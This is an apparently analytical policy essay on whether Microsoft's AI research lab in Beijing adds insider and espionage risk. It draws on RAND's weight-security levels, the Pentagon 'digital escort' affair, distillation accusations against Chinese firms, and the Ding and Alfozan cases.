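A company can employ AI researchers in Beijing without giving them a copy of its best model, or even a way to use it. Someone studying how a chatbot answers medical questions may only need to send it requests, while someone designing a new training method needs source code and many chips. The company can grant each kind of access separately, so what a dishonest or frightened employee could take ranges from nothing of value to the entire model.

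### Six kinds of access

| Access | What the person can do | What they could carry away |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Read what everyone else can read | Nothing secret |
| Source code | Read, and perhaps change, the programs that build and run models | Designs and training methods, in small files or from memory |
| API access | Send requests and read the answers | The answers, which can help to train another model |
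| Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) | Change how the model behaves | Little more than answers if the weights stay on the company's servers; the whole model if the person works on the weights directly |
| Weights | Copy, run and alter the model | The whole model |
| Training cluster (thousands of linked chips) | Run very large computing jobs | Whatever the jobs produce, including the weights of new models |

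RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how to protect weights and argued that they matter most because they combine the results of everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense. Access to a training cluster is also valuable, because it lets someone who could not pay such sums train a model.

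Researchers often need something between API access and a full copy. RAND described a way to let them fine-tune a model without reading its weights. The researcher sends in examples, gets back the outputs of the model's last layer, and then sends corrections, which the server passes back through the model. But a seemingly harmless program that reads out a single weight can leak all of them if it is run repeatedly. RAND also noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, so a company could hand over its model by letting researchers use their normal tools.

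Source code and know-how are harder to contain because they are small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work from weights to the methods that make models better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even the least capable attackers could readily exploit human weaknesses, for example when an employee says too much at a conference.

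Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. This would be a big change for a lab like Microsoft Research Asia, which recruited academics partly by letting them publish. Compartmentalisation matters less if the lab works only on research it will publish anyway. But if its researchers also discuss unpublished training methods with colleagues in Redmond, denying them access to the weights protects only part of what the company knows.

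### What Microsoft allows its researchers in China

Most public information about access at Microsoft's lab comes from *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*, and only some of it comes from the company. Microsoft said it restricts the lab's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (computer-generated images, sound or video). It also said it bars the lab from hiring or working with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military. Brad Smith went further in 2023, telling US lawmakers that Microsoft did no research in China on quantum computing or other sensitive technologies, according to The Standard.

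These rules cover research topics and partners. They could stop a researcher from developing a new facial recognition method, but they don't determine which computers the researcher can log in to.

Everything known about access to models, including the Beijing researchers' exclusion from early work with GPT-4, comes from unnamed people. They said staff in Vancouver could freely use computing power and OpenAI's systems. Neither Microsoft's statement nor these accounts covered source code, fine-tuning or weights, so "freely" could mean anything from unlimited API requests to something much closer to having a copy of the model.

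The GPT-4 restriction probably dates from autumn 2022, although no source confirms it. In January 2024 the newspaper placed it "last fall", which would normally mean autumn 2023. But by then GPT-4 had been on sale for months, and Microsoft had published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with it, on 22 March 2023. If the 2022 date is right, the restriction applied to a model that the public couldn't yet use, so it is poor evidence about what the Beijing staff could do with GPT-4 after its release.

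The Standard reported in August 2026 that US export controls on chips and AI models had restricted access to the most advanced technology for Microsoft's engineers in China. The report doesn't show how much Microsoft's own rules add to these legal limits.

The contrast with Vancouver shows that Microsoft uses location to decide who gets access. A researcher who moves there from Beijing has the same skills and perhaps the same relatives in China, but can use systems that were unavailable in Beijing. There may be good legal and security reasons for this. Even so, if the law allowed, Microsoft could give a Beijing account the same permissions or refuse them to a Vancouver one.

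### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of a model's weights gives them some protection that a training method lacks. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each is stored in two bytes. Sending it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

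A thief might not need all 2 terabytes. RAND warned that models still work fairly well when each parameter is shortened to 4 bits, which would reduce this one to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which handle any given request, and RAND thought that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model could give someone dangerous capabilities. The last column below uses one of RAND's suggested limits, which allows a server holding the weights to send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour.

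| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | About 570 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | About 140 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | About 36 years |

The time needed to copy a model's weights is the same whether the thief is in Beijing or Redmond. An engineer in Redmond with permission to copy the weights and a fast connection could take the model in an afternoon, while an engineer in Beijing whose only route to the weights is the 400-kilobyte server couldn't do it in a lifetime. Permissions and transfer limits can therefore prevent a theft that relocating the engineer would not.

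This arrangement works only if the weights are stored outside the Beijing office. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, so someone could carry a copy out of the office without using the network, and the local authorities could seize the machine it was on. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that AI labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become rarer. Bringing such a laptop to the Beijing office would expose the weights to the same risks.

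The limit also has to apply to all users combined. RAND suggested a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one person would need about 42 years to take the 500-gigabyte copy, but 50 people working together, or one intruder controlling all 50 accounts, could take it in ten months. RAND separately proposed keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which for that copy means under 5 gigabytes. The 50 quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, so a company that adopted them without the overall cap would have much weaker protection than RAND seems to have intended.

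The experts RAND consulted disagreed about limits like these. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap to apply, while others thought they wouldn't work and would seriously hamper legitimate research. The sceptics have a point about research offices, because a scientist studying the inside of a model may need to move a lot of data. RAND's alternative is an isolated room where people can work on the weights as they like but can't connect anything or carry electronics in or out. A room like that in Beijing would require keeping a copy of the weights there.

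### How secure the weights would have to be

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop. Level 1 is enough to stop amateurs, and level 2 to stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercrime groups and a company's own employees. Level 4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

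RAND's level 2 requires a company to keep weights on servers and off laptops, but it doesn't protect against insiders. Any office whose staff can work with the weights therefore needs at least level 3. At that level, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them in an isolated room, and at most 20 make copies. Microsoft Research Asia has 200 to 300 researchers. Even if it took all 100 of the company's places for running code, at least half of its researchers would not get one.

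RAND's experts also disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The levels are a rough guide based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them with real attacks on companies at each level.

Level 3 is too low to protect against the Chinese state. Level 4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output and four independent layers of security. Level 5 adds almost complete isolation and eight layers. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. At the extremes, some of its experts thought level 3 was sufficient against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously slow a top-priority operation.

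*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn level 5, the top level, into detailed requirements. The first version, from May 2026, concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing skills within an organisation. It leaves many other controls for later versions, so it does not give companies a complete list of what level 5 requires.

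A Chinese intelligence agency can also attack servers in the United States, so the owner of a frontier model needs strong protection whether or not it has an office in Beijing. Closing the office would remove one possible route to the weights. How much that helps depends on what access the staff had, and staff with only API access mostly couldn't reach the weights anyway.

### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

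The best documented failure of Microsoft's controls in China involved technical support engineers, not AI research. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held sensitive information just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

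The department required anyone handling this information to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft's workforce was spread around the world. Indy Crowley, a manager who dealt with federal officials, said the company decided against hiring enough Americans because the labour costs would have made the government's move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead took what Crowley called "the path of least resistance" and hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who would supervise the foreign engineers.

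An engineer in China would file a request to do a job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug. An escort picked up the request and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour and required a "secret" clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement, said that if someone ran a malicious program called "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". US government guidance on escorting maintenance workers in person had called for "technically qualified" escorts.

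Microsoft said that its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also cited automated code checks and an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States examined requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said that activity logs could reveal problems and that the remaining risk was minimal. Erickson believed that only a limited range of systems was vulnerable to disruption. ProPublica reported no known attack through the escorts, but said it was difficult to know whether one had happened.

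Microsoft's phrase "no direct access" is accurate but not very reassuring, because someone without direct access can still write commands for others to run. The same problem could arise in AI research. A scientist in Beijing might write a program that a colleague in Redmond runs on a cluster holding a model's weights. If the colleague doesn't fully understand the program, it could copy the weights while also doing something useful. RAND's limit on output would help even if nobody noticed that the program was malicious. It wouldn't stop the program from damaging the model, a danger that RAND excluded from its study.

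The government's review of the arrangement was weak too. Microsoft maintained that it had told the Defense Department about the escorts. The 125-page security plan it submitted in February 2025, which ProPublica obtained that August, described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but never mentioned China or foreign engineers. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the firm it hired to assess its compliance, but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos strongly denied.

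The Pentagon's case bears on Roger Cressey's complaint that outsiders need to see exactly which rules Microsoft follows at the AI lab. Pentagon officials had approved a 125-page description of the controls, much longer than any public description of the lab's guardrails. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, still didn't know that engineers in China were involved, and said the department had failed to ask "the perfect question".

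Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud within weeks of the first report. ProPublica found that the company had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for civilian agencies, and Microsoft later suggested that it would stop using China-based engineers there too. According to ProPublica, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced in August a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about".

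In September the Pentagon banned suppliers from using staff in China on its cloud systems and required the escorts who supervise other foreign workers to understand the technology involved. Congress put the ban into law in December. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month about the investigation and the audit.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) described a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* described a ban on citizens of those countries. A Chinese citizen working as an engineer in Vancouver would be barred under the second description but not the first. If Congress wrote similar rules for AI models, the choice between location and citizenship would determine whether a company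 could comply by moving researchers out of Beijing.

### Answers that reach China without an office

Chinese companies can use American models without employing anyone at an American lab, for example by buying access to OpenAI's models through Azure. According to The Standard, Microsoft sells this access as part of a wider business that helps companies such as ByteDance and the clothing retailer Shein operate abroad. By the mid-2020s this had become Microsoft's largest source of China-linked business, though sales were small by the company's standards. Analysts doubted that the AI part would last, because Chinese models such as Kimi were much cheaper and increasingly competitive.

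Microsoft kept its own researchers in Beijing away from an early version of GPT-4 and later sold OpenAI's models to companies there. Together, these policies make more sense as a way to protect unreleased models than as a way to keep the abilities of American models out of China altogether.

US officials also accuse Chinese companies of using American models to train their own. Training one model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation, and it needs only API access. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based groups were doing this on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the groups allegedly hid behind proxy accounts and used tricks to get around the models' safeguards. The Chinese embassy called the accusation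 "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a more detailed accusation in an advisory on 8 September. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also thought that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

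The agencies also claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, CyberScoop reported. The number of tokens can't prove this. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, or a few gigabytes of text, while RAND cited a rumour that GPT-4's training data had exceeded 10 terabytes. A model can learn much more per word from a strong model's answers than from ordinary web pages, so a few billion tokens could still matter a great deal. But a company also needs chips, other data and skilled engineers to use them.

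Someone at a research office with RAND's 1-gigabyte monthly quota would need decades to steal the 500-gigabyte copy of the weights, but could take about 200 million tokens of the model's answers every month. Limits designed to protect weights therefore do little to prevent distillation. A company has to watch for distillation separately by looking for unusual patterns of requests. RAND recommended that no user have a private connection that avoids this monitoring, and staff at a research office are among the people most likely to want one.

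Closing the Beijing lab would not have stopped the campaigns that the agencies described, but it could cut off access that ordinary customers don't have. Researchers may see a model months before its release, or receive the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word as well as its output. Both kinds of access would be useful to a competitor. It is not publicly known whether anyone at an American lab in China has had such access to a frontier model since GPT-4.

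### Records that would settle the question

The Pentagon's rules of September 2025 are a good guide to what evidence to ask for. ProPublica reported that cloud suppliers must now keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. The defence secretary must also brief congressional committees every year on security incidents and how well the controls work. These rules apply to the Pentagon's cloud, not to AI laboratories, but a company could keep the same records for its research offices.

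The most useful record for Microsoft's Beijing lab would be a dated list of which accounts could use or fine-tune each model, read source code, run jobs on clusters abroad or open files containing weights. Logs would show what people did with those permissions and how much data left the servers. They should also cover programs that staff in Beijing wrote and somebody elsewhere ran, since the escorts showed how easily that work can be hidden under another person's account. The company should not choose or pay the auditor.

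It would also help to run the test RAND recommends at level 3, in which an expert outside team gets an employee's login and tries to break in. If the team started with a Beijing researcher's account and reached a frontier model's weights, Microsoft's restrictions on facial recognition and quantum computing would provide little reassurance. If it failed, and several years of logs showed only monitored API requests, the case for closing the lab would need grounds other than stolen weights. Neither result would show what researchers had learned from conversations with colleagues, because logs don't record them.

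## Whether an office in a rival state adds insider risk

An employee's permissions limit what they can steal, but whether they try depends on who approaches them and what happens if they refuse. An office in Beijing adds insider risk if an employee there is more likely to steal than the same person would be in Seattle with the same permissions. There are good reasons to expect this, but the best-known recent cases all involve people at American headquarters.

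### How a government could reach the staff

Recruitment rarely begins with a request for secrets. An approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, according to Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). A Chinese intelligence officer can approach the same person repeatedly in Beijing with little danger, but would risk arrest doing so in California.

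Location probably matters most for how much pressure the authorities can put on an employee. Someone who lives in Beijing depends on the local authorities for their freedom to travel and perhaps for a spouse's job. A researcher who moves to Vancouver escapes some of this, but their parents may still live in China. Moving staff therefore protects them better than it protects their relatives, and the authorities can use the relatives to pressure them.

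The police can also enter an office in their own country. In March 2023 Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, said Chinese authorities had detained all five of its staff in Beijing, who were Chinese nationals, and closed the office. Mintz did no AI research, but the case shows how little a foreign owner can do once the police arrive. Police who raided an AI lab would get the data stored on its machines and access to any systems they could force the staff to open.

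Finally, staff can leave for a competitor, which is usually legal. A local office makes this easier, because a researcher in Beijing can join a Chinese company without relocating. A job offer can also lead to theft, because someone planning to leave has a reason to collect material useful in the next job.

### What China's intelligence law requires

People who want to close the offices often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. It requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law" (in English translation) and to keep secret what they know about that work. The state promises to protect those who help.

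Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for necessary help, though the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require". Article 16 lets officers who have approval and show identification enter restricted premises and examine or take files. Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, and prosecution in serious cases. It doesn't specify whether politely refusing to help counts as obstruction.

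Lawyers and China specialists disagree about how far Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law reaches. Murray Scot Tanner, who studies China's security services, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that the law shifted people's duties from defending against foreign spies towards helping China's own spies. On that reading, an agency could order an engineer to copy a model.

Huawei gave US regulators a legal opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not give the government the power to make Huawei plant spying tools in its equipment. Supporters of a narrower reading of Article 7 point to its words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued that Western commentators overstate the importance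 of Article 7, partly because the Chinese state had ways to get cooperation without it.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, argued similarly against Huawei that the wording of the statute matters less than whether a company could refuse the government in practice. This seems right, because a company that objects to an American surveillance order can take it to a court that sometimes rules against the government. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court protecting an engineer who refused the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so repealing Article 7 would reduce the risk very little.

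The article covers Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary as an organisation, but it also covers Chinese citizens, without specifying where they must live. A Chinese citizen at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle therefore arguably has the same duty as one in Beijing, although Chinese police can detain only the one in Beijing.

There is no public case of Chinese authorities using Article 7 against a foreign AI lab. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who received such a request would also have a duty to keep it secret.

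### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The clearest proven case of AI theft by an employee happened at Google in the United States. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on a company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped Ding avoid detection.

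The files described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train large AI models. They covered its own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The material prosecutors described did not include model weights, so securing the weights would not have prevented this theft.

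Ding was looking for work in China at the time. Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 Ding founded another company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Ding also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. The indictment alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building that month while Ding was in China. If so, Google's records could be wrong about which country an employee was in.

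In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage differs from trade secret theft mainly in requiring that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had decided that the foreign government didn't need to sponsor the theft and the thief didn't need to hand over any secrets, Courthouse News reported.

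Even on that reading, Chhabria found too little evidence for the seven espionage counts. He threw them out on 20 August and upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that there was no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

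Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

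The court record supports the claim that a well-placed employee at headquarters took valuable secrets for a business in China, but prosecutors couldn't prove intent to help the Chinese state. The case therefore doesn't prove that Beijing steals AI secrets through insiders, though people often cite it as proof. The theft was still bad for Google, because a rival could have used the material whether or not a government had asked for it.

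### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI's San Francisco office, and OpenAI dismissed Alfozan the same day. Prosecutors say that around 28 September Alfozan hid a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone behind a television in an executive conference room. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), reports that Alfozan had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025 and had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

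Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan for a new AI venture and that the two frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal allegedly wrote in May, and Alfozan replied "100", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

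None of this has been tested at trial. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. They said that a Saudi military official had booked flights for Alfozan's wife and baby after the arrest. The defence replied that the official was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem.

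The judge first held Alfozan as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

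If the charge is true, the case shows that someone can threaten a company's secrets without access to its models. But it involves a country that the United States counts as a partner, so it wouldn't show that the danger comes only from rival states.

The arrest drew attention to how much OpenAI's staff could see. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, as AsiaOne reported, that the company had kept most of its code in one large repository, where anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls and that the shared one does not contain model weights. An engineer at a headquarters with this kind of shared repository could learn more than a researcher in Beijing whose employer allowed only API access.

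### The Nvidia affair

A reported spying scandal at a US technology company is easy to overstate. The chief executive reportedly lost his position after admitting to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. US officials reportedly believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the woman, an executive at another company. Ma wrote that surveillance reportedly showed her passing information to Beijing.

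The alleged spying has not been proved, though the affair is admitted. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation and doesn't think company secrets or national security were compromised. The public evidence doesn't show what information, if any, came from Nvidia.

Even if the officials are right, the suspected spy would have been an outsider with personal access to the head of the company, not a member of the research staff. No restriction on a laboratory in China would have prevented that. The affair gives reasonable grounds for protecting senior people, but it is poor evidence about research offices.

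### Why no theft from a research office has come to light

Defenders of Microsoft's lab in China can fairly point out that, after 28 years, there is no documented case of an employee stealing AI secrets from an American company's research office in the country. They can also point to cases in the United States besides the Google and OpenAI ones. For example, the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes an indictment of three engineers in San Jose who allegedly took data from Google and other companies and sent some of it to Iran.

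Outside AI, employees at foreign sites have taken secrets. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had misappropriated data about its technology, though it did not think the loss was material to its business. The Chinese wind turbine company Sinovel recruited an engineer at the Austrian office of American Superconductor, a US energy technology firm. In 2011 the engineer downloaded the firm's source code from a computer in Wisconsin, and a US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. Moving staff to a friendly country would not have stopped that theft, because the engineer already worked in one.

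The absence of a known AI case is weak evidence. American prosecutors can search homes and seize laptops in California but not in Beijing. Chinese police have little reason to expose a theft that helps a Chinese company, and even less if their own government arranged it. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, because publicity would strengthen the case for closing the office. Most of the lab's work was also going to be published, so there was less to steal.

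The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that few occurred unless outsiders would have found out about them. As a rough illustration, suppose that Microsoft's lab had employed 200 people for all 28 years, or 5,600 working years, and that each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing something in a given year. We would then expect between five and six thefts. The chance of hearing of none would be about 57 percent if only one theft in ten became public, but below 1 percent if every theft did.

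Insider cases are concentrated at headquarters, so closing every office in China would leave a serious insider problem. This concentration doesn't show that headquarters staff are less trustworthy. More people work there, they can reach more secrets, and American investigators are nearby.

### An example with invented figures

The insider risk an office adds depends on how many people can reach the secrets and how likely each is to steal them. The following figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

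Suppose 1,000 people at headquarters can reach a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance of at least one theft that year is about 9.5 percent.

If the company also gives this access to 50 people at an office in a rival state, and the added pressure there gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 13.9 percent. The office would have less than 5 percent of the people with access but account for about a third of the expected thefts.

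| Who can reach the weights (all figures invented) | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at headquarters, each at 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| The same, plus 50 at the office, each at 1 in 1,000 | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 50 at the office, each at 1 in 10,000 | 10.0% |
| The same, plus those 50 moved to a third country, each at 1 in 5,000 | 10.4% |
| 1,000 at headquarters; the office has no access to weights | 9.5% |
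| 500 at headquarters, plus 50 at the office, each at 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |

People who want to keep an office under restrictions argue that if it has no access, it adds no insider risk, however much pressure its staff face. Critics doubt that such an office really has no access, pointing to Microsoft's digital escorts, who ran commands for engineers in China. Restrictions on project topics and partners don't resolve this doubt.

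The tenfold difference in risk is also open to dispute. Defenders of the offices could argue that a foreign intelligence agency will concentrate on the people with the best access, who are at headquarters. Someone who takes Chinese police powers seriously might think that even 1 in 1,000 is too low. The case for moving staff depends on a view between these two, that most of the added risk comes from living in China and disappears when the employee leaves. If having relatives in China matters more than where the employee lives, the third-country figure should be closer to the office's.

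In the last row, halving the number of people with access at headquarters would offset the whole risk from the 50 people abroad, which is a problem for arguments that concentrate on the office. A company could reduce the risk further by also denying the office access to the weights. Doing both seems a sensible place to start, whatever the company decides about Beijing.

The calculation treats every theft as equally bad and every decision to steal as independent. An intelligence agency that controlled the whole office could get several people to cooperate, which would defeat rules requiring two employees to approve a transfer. The example also covers only weights, but Ding took plans for chips and software.

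### How the AI companies have responded

The companies that build the most capable models have hired people to find spies. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to figures Ma reported from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. These companies have also grown quickly, so some of the increase may not reflect greater concern about spies.

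The AI labs have also changed their buildings and procedures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from a Financial Times investigation, that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

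In August, two months before the arrest, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security systems, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, doubted that AI companies would accept the delays that security brings, and wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI and Anthropic are taking these steps without a known research site in China, which suggests that they see a large risk at home. But the same measures would be harder to apply in Beijing. A former CIA officer could hardly investigate there which employees had met Chinese intelligence. Even a local security team would be investigating its own government, which has ample means to punish the team under the counter-espionage law it broadened in 2023. An office in a rival state may therefore add risk because its staff face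 more pressure and the employer is less able to notice when someone gives in.

### Vetting staff by nationality

If Chinese citizens face more pressure from the Chinese government, a company might restrict their access wherever they work. Defenders of vetting by nationality argue that foreign governments choose whom to approach partly on that basis, so a company that ignores nationality loses useful information. The US government already considers relatives and contacts abroad when it grants security clearances, and its deemed-export rules depend on citizenship.

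Some defenders say fear of seeming prejudiced has made companies careless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said its human resources staff had called it racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A company can take that espionage seriously without suspecting every Chinese colleague, but it can also err by worrying too little or by suspecting too many people.

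Critics point to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. When the programme ended, Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in the cases, but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

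Judge Chhabria raised similar doubts in Ding's case in 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage charges if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Both rulings on the verdict fit a reasonable view that Ding was guilty of theft and the government had claimed too much about China.

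Suspicion harms companies as well as the people they suspect, because the many Chinese-born researchers in American AI can work elsewhere. Shunyu Yao, who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of the decision to leave. One person's account is weak evidence of a wider trend, but AI companies compete hard for a small number of such researchers.

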